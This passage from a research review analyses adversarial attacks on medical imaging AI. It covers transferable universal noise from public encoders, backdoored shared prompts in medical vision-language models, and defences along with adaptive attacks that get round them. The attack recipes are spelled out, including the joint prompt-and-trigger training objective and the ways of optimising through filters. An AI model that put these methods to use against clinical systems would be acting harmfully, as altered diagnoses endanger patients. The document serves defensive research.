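In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) found that an attacker may not need medical images. They used ordinary photographs to compute universal noise against networks that had started from ImageNet weights. Noise with 4 per cent of the magnitude of an average image changed about 80 per cent of one network's answers on skin lesions and about 50 per cent on chest X-rays. The attack used the target's own weights, so it shows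 transfer between kinds of image, not between models.

Minagi and colleagues then trained the same architecture from random weights and doubled the size of the noise. Even so, noise made from photographs changed only 50 per cent of answers on skin lesions and 22 per cent on chest X-rays. On retinal scans it changed 75 per cent, so avoiding pretraining did not reliably prevent the attack. They also suggested pretraining on unlabelled medical images as a possible remedy. Many medical foundation models are now trained this way, but their weights are public, so attackers can use them as surrogates.

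### Frozen encoders, LoRA and full fine-tuning

A developer who freezes a public encoder leaves the attacker with an exact copy of it. LoRA changes the encoder in a restricted way. It replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where A has only r rows and B only r columns. If noise changes the input to this layer by Δh, the output changes by WΔh + BAΔh. The second term is zero whenever AΔh = 0. In a layer 768 numbers wide with r = 8, this holds for at least 760 of the 768 independent directions, and a disturbance along any of them passes through W′ exactly as it would through the public W. LoRA can still change the model's behaviour a great deal through the remaining directions, but much of what the attacker learned about the public encoder stays valid. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, although in practice it may change the weights very little.

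In tests on ordinary photographs, LoRA consistently gave little protection, but results for full fine-tuning differed sharply between studies. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, attacked public encoders and tested the resulting noise on versions fine-tuned for ten other datasets. The table shows the share of attacked images that the adapted models got wrong. The first three rows come from Pulfer and colleagues and the last three from Zheng and colleagues.

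| Public encoder | Typical size of noise, in steps of 255 | Errors after LoRA | Errors after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.5 | 89.6% | 7.6% |
| MAE | 2.5 | 84.4% | 12.7% |
| MSN | 2.5 | 86.0% | 15.5% |
| DINO | close to 10 | 94.3% | 88.1% |
| MAE | close to 10 | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| AugReg | close to 10 | 95.8% | 96.4% |

The size of the noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues used ε = 10/255 with large PGD steps, which should change most pixels by close to the maximum allowed. Their method also searches for the encoder's most vulnerable layers instead of attacking only its final output. But NRDM, an older attack on one fixed layer, still produced an error rate of 82.5 per cent after full fine-tuning at the same ε, so the layer search accounts for only about ten percentage points. Pulfer and colleagues also tested on ten easily distinguished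 classes, while most of Zheng and colleagues' ten datasets require finer distinctions, such as between car models.

The task can also determine how far fine-tuning moves a model from the public encoder. When Zheng and colleagues adapted DINO to read house numbers, attacks caused an error rate of 37 per cent after full fine-tuning and 78 per cent after LoRA. House numbers do not look much like the photographs used in pretraining, so full fine-tuning may have had to change more of the encoder. A pathology encoder adapted to another pathology task might change much less.

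Full fine-tuning therefore seems to protect against faint noise but not reliably against stronger noise. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* also reports that its universal attacks stayed highly effective after full fine-tuning. Medical attackers may well use strong noise, since the pathology pattern computed on UNI2-h had twice the ε of Zheng and colleagues' attack.

No published study appears to compare all three ways of adapting a medical foundation model under transferred attacks. The nearest medical comparison is the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, which used image corruptions instead of attacks. Intersection over union fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. Most of that gap came from SAM-Med2D, which lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning under general corruptions, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021. LoRA also gave lower scores on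 clean images, so poor adaptation may partly explain its larger losses.

### Backdoors in shared prompts

Hospitals might share learned prompts as well as encoders. In prompt learning, a developer freezes both encoders of an image-text model and trains a short list of vectors that goes in front of each class name. The resulting prompt is small and easy to publish. Khan and colleagues tested whether a malicious prompt made for one medical model would also work on another.

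They planted backdoors. The adversarial noise covered so far doesn't change the model, and it causes errors only on the altered images. To plant a backdoor, the attacker tampers with the model or its prompt before a hospital uses it. The system then works normally until an image contains the attacker's trigger, and the backdoor remains until someone removes it. The attacker needs access twice, first to supply the prompt and later to add the trigger to an image.

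The prompt p and trigger noise δ are trained together:

$$\min_{p,\ |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f(x;p),\,y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(f(B(x);p),\,\eta(y)\big).$$

The first sum keeps the answers correct on clean images. In the second, B(x) is the image with the trigger and η(y) is the class the attacker wants. The researchers used 32 images per class, poisoned 5 per cent of the data and set ε to 8/255. They also put a fixed 24×24-pixel patch, exempt from the ε limit, in the corner of each triggered image.

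Khan and colleagues measured transfer by moving the prompt and trigger unchanged to a second model. They subtracted the transferred backdoor's success rate from that of a backdoor trained directly on the second model. From MedCLIP to BiomedCLIP, the difference was below 0.1. Since backdoors trained directly on BiomedCLIP worked almost every time, the transferred ones must have worked on roughly 90 per cent of triggered images or more. Backdoors moved from BiomedCLIP to MedCLIP became much weaker. Between the pathology models PLIP and QuiltNet, transfer was about equal in both directions but varied with the dataset.

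BiomedCLIP may be an easy target. Khan and colleagues quote results from Hanif and colleagues (2024), who introduced this kind of backdoor and compared it with BadNets, an older method that uses a simple patch as its trigger. BadNets succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time on BiomedCLIP but only 28 to 51 per cent on MedCLIP. A model that responds so readily to a patch could also respond to a backdoor made on another model. The asymmetry would then reflect BiomedCLIP's own weakness more than any similarity between the two models.

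Some apparent transfer may also come from a prompt that fits the second model badly. On DigestPath, a set of digestive-tissue images, the backdoor kept almost all its strength between PLIP and QuiltNet, but the transferred prompt considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. If a prompt made the model assign every image to the attacker's class, the backdoor success rate would be perfect even without a trigger. How often the model assigns images without a trigger to that class would show how much this matters, but the study's transfer results include only clean accuracy and backdoor success.

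In one example of this problem, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026, *Secure yet fragile*) planted backdoors during federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling patient data. On colorectal tissue, one backdoor succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, but accuracy on clean images was only 18.7 per cent, compared with 84.7 per cent for the model without a backdoor. Any routine check would have caught that model. The prompts that Khan and colleagues trained were far harder to detect on the model they were made for, because clean accuracy usually stayed close to normal.

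These results extend the exposure claim to shared prompts. They are weaker evidence on whether shared pretraining causes transfer, because the study did not compare models that share pretraining with models that don't.

### Fragility with and without pretraining

The fragility claim has the weakest evidence. Comparisons such as SAM-Med3D against networks trained on one dataset, or MedGemma against general models, vary too many factors at once. Bortsova and colleagues held the architecture and task constant, but they tested only transferred attacks. These can fail even against a fragile target if the surrogate is a poor match.

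Minagi and colleagues came closer because they attacked each network using its own weights. Noise computed from real chest X-rays made the pretrained network misclassify almost every test image. On the network trained from random weights, it changed only 45.9 per cent of answers at 8 per cent noise. The two networks were about equally accurate on clean images, so pretraining appears to have made the first more fragile. However, the test images were split evenly between two classes, so noise that pushed every image into one class would change about half of an accurate network's answers and leave it no better than guessing. The second network may therefore have failed almost as badly.

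Another obstacle is that ordinary medical classifiers may already be as fragile as a test can measure. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports accuracy of at most 0.04 per cent under attack for classifiers with standard training. If pretrained and unpretrained networks both score zero at a given ε, the test can't show which is more fragile. Researchers would need to test smaller values of ε or find the smallest ε that changes each answer.

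*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested small networks trained from scratch on seven medical datasets, using FGSM at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and short PGD attacks. It deliberately left out large pretrained models, so it covers only the from-scratch half of the comparison.

Fime and colleagues cover part of the other half, with direct attacks on OpenAI's CLIP adapted to organ images from CT. They combined the institutions' training in four ways. With a frozen encoder, three of the four had accuracy below 6 per cent under the weakest PGD attack. After full fine-tuning, the same three had accuracy of 89 to 96 per cent. This might mean full fine-tuning removes much of the fragility a model inherits from its encoder, but the attack took only ten steps of 0.0006, so it could move a pixel value by no more than about 1.5/255 from its starting point. With the fourth method,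 accuracy under attack was 77 per cent with a frozen encoder and 5 per cent after full fine-tuning. The attack success rate on the fully fine-tuned model was only 9 per cent, so that model had probably failed to learn the task. The study compares ways of adapting a pretrained model and has no version trained from random weights, so it can't show what pretraining itself does.

### Arguments in favour of sharing

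Avoiding pretraining could harm patients more than the attacks would. When Bortsova and colleagues trained eye-disease networks on only about 3,900 images, AUROC was 0.88 with ImageNet pretraining and 0.61 without. Transferred attacks hardly affected the network without pretraining, but it was already not much better than guessing. Attacks lowered the pretrained network's AUROC to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture. Unless attacks are common, a hospital with little data would probably still be better off with the pretrained network.

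Supporters of foundation models also expect broad training to make models more robust. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains the reasoning for pathology: encoders trained on slides from many laboratories and scanners should cope better with differences in staining and scanning than a network pretrained on ImageNet. It also calls the evidence "not one-sided", because performance still varies between hospitals. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites work in which many pathology models encoded differences between medical centres more strongly than relevant biology. It adds that the distilled model H0-mini was more robust to changes in staining and scanner than larger models. Both sources discuss natural variation, which a model can handle well and still fail under attack, as DINOv2 did. This argument therefore does little to answer the fragility claim.

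A better argument is that one repair to a shared encoder can protect every tool that uses it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with XCiT, a public vision transformer that other researchers had pretrained on adversarial images. They fine-tuned it for several tasks and attacked the resulting models. Error rates were below 30 per cent after full fine-tuning and below 45 per cent after LoRA, compared with averages of 93 and 95 per cent for ordinary encoders. The architectures differ, so adversarial pretraining may not explain all of this large gap. In 2021, Bortsova and colleagues had left open whether adversarial pretraining would help against transferred attacks or make them easier by making models more alike. It appears to have helped in Zheng and colleagues' tests on photographs. However, the adversarial patches in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* worked just as well on an encoder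 with adversarial training.

A repaired encoder would be harder to roll out to hospitals than a software update because its embeddings would differ from the old ones. Developers would have to retrain each head, recompute any stored search index and check the tool's accuracy again. Tools whose developers did not do this would stay exposed.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They advise developers of security-critical medical systems to consider using fewer standard components, including pretrained weights, and disclosing less about the design, as long as performance does not suffer much. This makes a good surrogate harder to build, but each developer then has to find and fix weaknesses alone. Sharing is the better choice if someone maintains a hardened encoder and developers adopt it. Otherwise, shared weights expose hospitals to transfer attacks without giving them a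 common fix.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared the same medical model with and without shared foundation-model pretraining under the same attacks. Such a study would keep the architecture, clinical task and attack budgets fixed and vary only the starting weights.

| Starting weights | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Random | Shows what training on the task alone produces |
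| Pretrained on ordinary photographs | Separates medical pretraining from pretraining in general |
| Private medical encoder | Has the benefits of medical pretraining without public weights |
| Public medical encoder | Adds the shared weights |

The private encoder is the most important and most expensive control. Researchers would train it by the same method as the public encoder, on a similar number of images from different patients, and withhold its weights from the simulated attacker. Without it, they could not tell whether a weakness came from medical pretraining or from the attacker having the public encoder's weights.

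The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Train several copies of each version with different random seeds. Use full fine-tuning for all four, and add frozen and LoRA versions of the three pretrained ones.
2. Keep only test images that every version classifies correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy do not look like differences in robustness.
3. To measure fragility, attack each model with its own weights, starting well below 1/255, and record the smallest ε that changes each answer.
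4. To measure transfer, compute noise on the public encoder and on a separate set of trained classifiers, then test it on every version.
5. To measure exposure, train heads for several other clinical tasks on the public encoder and count how many fail under the same noise.
6. As a control, repeat each attack with its pixel changes randomly shuffled, as Bortsova and colleagues did.

If both medical versions broke at a smaller ε than the randomly initialised one in step 3, medical pretraining would be making models more fragile. If they were equally hard to break in step 3 but noise from the public encoder harmed only the version built on it, the shared weights would be the problem. If that noise harmed the private version just as much, keeping weights secret would offer little protection, and the attack would more likely transfer because the models were trained by the same method or represent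 tissue in similar ways.

Lymph-node tiles would be a good place to start, because Bortsova and colleagues' networks reached the same clean AUROC on them with and without pretraining. Vision transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks to learn from scratch, so researchers might have to enlarge the training set to get equal AUROCs. They should also include a task with few labelled images, since hospitals benefit most from a public encoder when their own data are scarce.

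## Defences and how well they hold

A hospital can clean each image before it reaches the model, train the model on attacked images, or harden the encoder that many tools share. In tests, each defence reduces the damage from at least some attacks, but few of the tests include an attacker who knows about the defence and plans for it.

### Cleaning the input

Shang and colleagues tried four filters against Medusa, their attack on medical search systems:

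- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels.
- Random resizing and padding changes the scale and position of the image, so that the noise no longer lines up with the model's grid.
- ComDefend uses a small neural network to compress the image and rebuild it without fine noise.
- DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove that noise and, ideally, the attacker's noise too.

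Adversarial noise that relies on the combined effect of changes to thousands of pixels can survive rounding. Reducing an image from 8 bits to 4 leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. A pixel of value 120 rounds to 119. If the attacker raises it to 126, it still rounds to 119 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 128, it rounds to 136, so the change grows from 8 to 17. Across pixels of many different values, a change of 8 crosses a rounding boundary about 8 times in 17. Each crossing shifts the rounded value by 17, so the average change is still about 8.

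The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the pneumonia task. The baselines are the two earlier attacks, ENS and SVRE, which are not designed to make the model report pneumonia.

| Filter | Medusa, LLaVA-Med | Baselines, LLaVA-Med | Medusa, LLaVA | Baselines, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52 | 20–21 | 51 | 17–21 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 55 | 24–29 | 51 | 21–22 |
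| ComDefend | 57 | 22–31 | 44 | 19–25 |
| DiffPure | 43 | 17–19 | 39 | 14–18 |

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper does not report the retriever or the ε used in this test. At an ε of 8/255 without a filter, Medusa succeeded with LLaVA-Med on 98 per cent of images for PMC-CLIP, 66 per cent for BiomedCLIP and 63 per cent for MONET. Compared with those rates, the filters removed 41 to 55 points if the test used PMC-CLIP, but only 9 to 23 if it used BiomedCLIP. The test probably did not use MONET, since the baselines never exceeded 10 per cent on it without a filter. The figures could also be averages over all three retrievers.

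Shang and colleagues do not report how the filters affect clean X-rays. A filter that blurs away detail could itself cause the system to report pneumonia, and those errors would be counted as successful attacks. DiffPure might also erase a small nodule when its image generator restores a typical-looking lung.

Ghosh and colleagues tested Gaussian noise and ComDefend as defences against MedFocusLeak, an attack that hides adversarial noise in the background of a scan. They report scores from their GPT-4 judge for two models but don't say which defence produced them.

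| Target | MedFocusLeak, before and after | M-Attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.75 → 0.51 | 0.66 → 0.42 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.68 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.21 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that MedFocusLeak "remains effective under standard defenses". It kept its lead over M-Attack, but the filtering lowered both attacks' scores by almost the same amount. On BioMedLlama-Vision, MedFocusLeak's score fell by more than half, to 0.32. Under the judge's instructions, an answer with no medically important change scores 0.2 to 0.3, so the attack may have had little effect after filtering. On Qwen2.5-VL, its score of 0.51 still suggests real changes to the findings.

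When discussing the defences for GPT-5 and Gemini, the paper cites AvgSim, which measures the similarity between the clean and attacked images. AvgSim can't show whether a filter protected the models' answers.

Liu and colleagues found that adding random noise of up to ±1/255 to every tile undid most of the damage from their single-tile attack on whole-slide pathology models. This is surprising, because such faint noise barely alters a perturbation of up to 4/255. The attack may have depended on a precise combination of pixel values, which even slight noise could disrupt. The defence is easy to deploy, since software can add the noise just before encoding the tiles, without any retraining. But an attacker could look for a perturbation that is less sensitive to noise.

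### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model's weights θ so that attacks within the budget do less harm:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the developer first approximates the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, by holding the weights fixed and running a few PGD steps to find noise that raises the loss. The developer then works on the outer minimum by holding the noise fixed and updating the weights to lower the loss on the noisy images. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

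Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images. Suppose, for example, that a disease darkens one spot on a scan by 100 steps and brightens 1,000 other pixels by 2 steps each. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can turn the faint brightening into a darkening of 6 steps, but can reduce the spot's darkening only from 100 steps to 92. Adversarial training therefore teaches the model to rely on the spot and ignore the faint pattern, which would have helped it on clean scans where the spot is hard to see.

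*SafeMed-R1* applies this method to Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, using about 89,000 questions on eight types of medical image. One version of the model answers directly. The other writes out its reasoning first and gets a second round of training, which rewards good reasoning while the simulated attacker tries to lower the reward.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under PGD |
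|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning, direct answers | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, direct answers | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 56 to 59 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than three. Training took a third longer, 192 hours instead of 144 for each type of image. Standard fine-tuning, by contrast, left the model far less accurate under attack than it had been with no medical training at all. (The untuned model's scores are whole percentages for every type of image, which suggests a smaller test sample, but the gap is too large for that to explain.)

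The reasoning version did two points better under attack than the direct version, but this is weak evidence that reasoning protects a model. The reasoning version also had an extra round of adversarial training, which could explain the difference. After standard fine-tuning, it did slightly worse under attack than the direct version.

The paper does not state the ε of its test attack, so it is unclear how strong an attack the model can withstand. For training, it lists ε = 0.01 and five PGD steps. Its equations add the noise to the image, but its settings list "input embeddings". If 0.01 refers to pixel values, it is about 2.5/255, an eighth of the budget that Wang and colleagues used for their pathology pattern. The training and test questions come from the same collection of datasets, so the results may not hold for another hospital's scans.

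*SafeMed-R1* includes no transferred attacks. In principle, a model that withstands the worst perturbation within a budget also withstands any transferred perturbation within that budget. In practice, this holds only to the extent that PGD found perturbations close to the worst case. Adversarial training is still a more general defence than a filter, since it does not depend on which surrogate the attacker chose.

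The framework also describes randomised smoothing, which can give a mathematical guarantee. The software adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with a total Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. But a change of 1/255 to every value of a 224-by-224 colour image already has length 1.52, and a change of 8/255 has length 12.2. A guarantee of this size would not cover the attacks in this literature. *SafeMed-R1* reports no certified radii and describes the calculation as too expensive for large models.

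### A hardened encoder for many tasks

Adversarial training for a single task protects only that task. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, try to harden an encoder once and reuse it for many tasks. Their defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders:

1. Take two public encoders that were pretrained by different methods, and fine-tune both on attacked images. One part of the loss rewards correct answers. The other keeps the distances between attacked images close to the distances between the clean originals.
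2. Train a third encoder locally, on clean images only.
3. For each clinical task, freeze all three encoders and train a head on each.
4. Combine the three predictions in a weighted vote that favours confident heads.

If mᵢ is the highest class probability from head i, the weight of its vote is

$$W_i=\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)} .$$

Suppose that on an attacked image, the two hardened encoders' heads have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the clean encoder's head has 0.5. Their weights are then 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, so the clean encoder hardly affects the answer. On an ordinary image, the clean encoder should be more confident and get more weight. This weighting depends on attacks lowering the clean encoder's confidence, but an attacker could instead try to make it confidently wrong.

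Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD with universal noise at ε = 10/255. The table shows accuracy on clean and attacked images, averaged over 11 ways of pretraining the attacked encoder. CIFAR10 is a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Task | No defence, clean / attacked | ZePAD hardened on CIFAR10, clean / attacked | ZePAD hardened on the task's own images, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
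| Objects and animals (STL10) | 82.6 / 52.0 | 84.9 / 73.2 | 82.5 / 73.1 |
| Animals (ANIMALS10) | 88.5 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 73.9 | 98.1 / 88.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1 / 33.2 | 65.3 / 51.3 | 73.4 / 62.5 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 / 17.2 | 83.3 / 55.0 | 94.5 / 74.9 |
| House numbers | 66.4 / 13.1 | 77.1 / 59.5 | 94.6 / 87.0 |

A single round of hardening helps on other tasks, but less when the new images look unlike those used for hardening. On house numbers, accuracy under attack was 27 points lower than with hardening on the task's own images. None of these datasets is medical, so the results don't show whether hardening on one type of tissue or scan protects another, which a hospital would want to know.

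The tests also don't show whether ZePAD would stay robust after full fine-tuning, because the encoders stay frozen while the heads learn each downstream task. Retraining the encoders on clean images could erase some of the robustness. Zheng and colleagues' tests of XCiT provide better evidence on this point. XCiT kept much of its resistance after full fine-tuning, though these tests also used ordinary photographs.

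Much of ZePAD's benefit comes from having several encoders. In one test on the animal photographs, a single encoder was 85.0 per cent accurate on clean images and 35.5 per cent accurate under attack. Adding the other two encoders without adversarial training raised these figures to 90.8 and 59.4 per cent, and adversarial training then raised them to 91.7 and 74.7 per cent. Without the locally trained clean encoder, clean accuracy was 84.5 per cent, slightly lower than the undefended system's. The "zero sacrifice" in the title therefore depends on comparing three encoders with one. Three encoders also take more computing time, which matters for slides with thousands of tiles. A small hospital may not have enough images to train the local encoder.

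ZePAD can also flag suspicious images by checking whether the hardened encoders are much more confident than the clean one. This check detected attacks with an average accuracy of 82.5 per cent on CIFAR10 and 63.9 per cent on images of house numbers. Even at the higher accuracy, false alarms would far outnumber detected attacks if attacks were rare. If a hospital processed 10,000 images, 10 of them attacked, and the detector were right 82.5 per cent of the time on both attacked and clean images, it would catch about eight attacks and raise about 1,750 false alarms.

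### Repairing noise in pretraining data

*Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise* presents RAN, a method meant to repair a model whose pretraining data contained adversarial noise. Unlike the other defences, RAN is not mainly for protecting a sound model from an altered scan.

The researchers trained CLIP models on radiology images and captions after altering 0 to 30 per cent of the pairs. They either added PGD noise to the image or changed up to five words of the caption, for instance to reverse a finding. When they trained simple classifiers on the resulting embeddings, altering 5 or 10 per cent of the pairs sometimes improved results on data similar to the training data, while higher levels worsened performance.

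RAN leaves the contaminated encoder alone and trains a small two-layer network on its embeddings. The loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,(L_{\text{MSE}}+L_{\text{COV}})+\beta\,L_{\text{ADV}} .$$

L_CE rewards correct answers, L_MSE keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, and L_COV stops different dimensions from carrying the same information. L_ADV is meant to keep the classes far apart, which could also make small attacks on a scan less likely to change the answer. (As printed, it pushes images away from the centre of their own class, presumably a misprint.)

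No repair of this kind can stop a strong attack on the encoder, because the small network, like any head, receives only the embedding.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a filter T that makes random choices, such as random resizing, the attacker includes the filter in the optimisation and averages over its choices:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[L\big(f(T(x+\delta))\big)\Big].$$

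The resulting noise has to work at many sizes and positions, so it may be weaker on an unfiltered image but should survive the filter better. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can apply it when computing the model's output and ignore it when computing the gradient. In a transfer attack, f is the surrogate, so the attacker only has to guess which filter the hospital uses. All four filters tested against Medusa are public.

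Blurring worked against the original pattern in Wang and colleagues' pathology attack but not against one optimised with the blur included, which shows why it matters to test defences against attacks optimised with them in place. MedFocusLeak's optimisation uses random crops, which gives it some preparation for defences, although it was not designed against the filters it was tested on.

| Defence | What the attacker took into account | Adaptive test |
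|---|---|---|
| Four filters against Medusa | Nothing about the filters | No |
| Gaussian noise and ComDefend against MedFocusLeak | Nothing about the filters | No |
| Random noise on whole slides | Apparently nothing about the noise | Apparently not |
| *SafeMed-R1* | The hardened model's own gradients | Partly |
| ZePAD | The two public encoders before hardening | Partly |
| RAN | Noise in the pretraining data | Not the purpose of the study |

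The first two defences, and apparently the third, were tested against attackers who did not try to evade them, so the results are closer to a best case for the defender. An attacker who planned for the filters would probably do better, which makes Medusa's remaining success more worrying.

*SafeMed-R1* comes closest to a proper adaptive test. Its defence is in the model's weights and, according to its equations, PGD is computed on the model under test, so the attack automatically accounts for the defence. But the paper notes that its tests did not exhaustively cover other types of attack, including attacks on the model's reasoning.

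In ZePAD's hardest test, the attacker had both public encoders and knew their pretraining data. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 52 to 89 per cent across six tasks. The attacker did not have the local encoder, and apparently had the public encoders only in their original form. A full adaptive attack would compute gradients through all three final encoders and the vote. Stronger noise also reduced average accuracy on CIFAR10, from 79.5 per cent at 10/255 to 57.8 per cent at 16/255.

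### Keeping the encoder secret

A hospital might not disclose which public encoder it uses. Lei and colleagues rely partly on this secrecy, arguing that an attacker would find it very hard to identify the two encoders a ZePAD user had chosen. But the 11 encoders in their study form only 55 pairs. An attacker could compute noise on all 11 together, although Wang and colleagues found that pooling encoders weakens the effect on each one. An attacker who can submit images to the tool could also try noise from each candidate encoder in turn and see which changes the answers most.

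A private encoder gives more protection because the attacker cannot download it, and Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much. Their UNI2-h pattern did less damage to Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath, whose weights the attack did not use, than to UNI2-h itself, but it still left both with accuracy below 50 per cent. If those two had been private, secrecy would have preserved some of their accuracy, but both tools would still have been unusable. Medusa also often succeeded against MONET and BiomedCLIP without their weights.

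Secrecy is also hard to restore after a leak, because the hospital would have to train a new encoder and then a new head for every tool. Few hospitals could do that, since Virchow2 alone needed 3.1 million slides. Outside researchers also can't look for weaknesses in a private encoder. Choosing an encoder unlike the popular ones might work better than hiding a similar one. With a trained head, CONCH, which learned from captioned images, lost only 17 points to the UNI2-h pattern, even though its weights are available to researchers. An attacker who knew a hospital used CONCH could still compute new noise on it directly.
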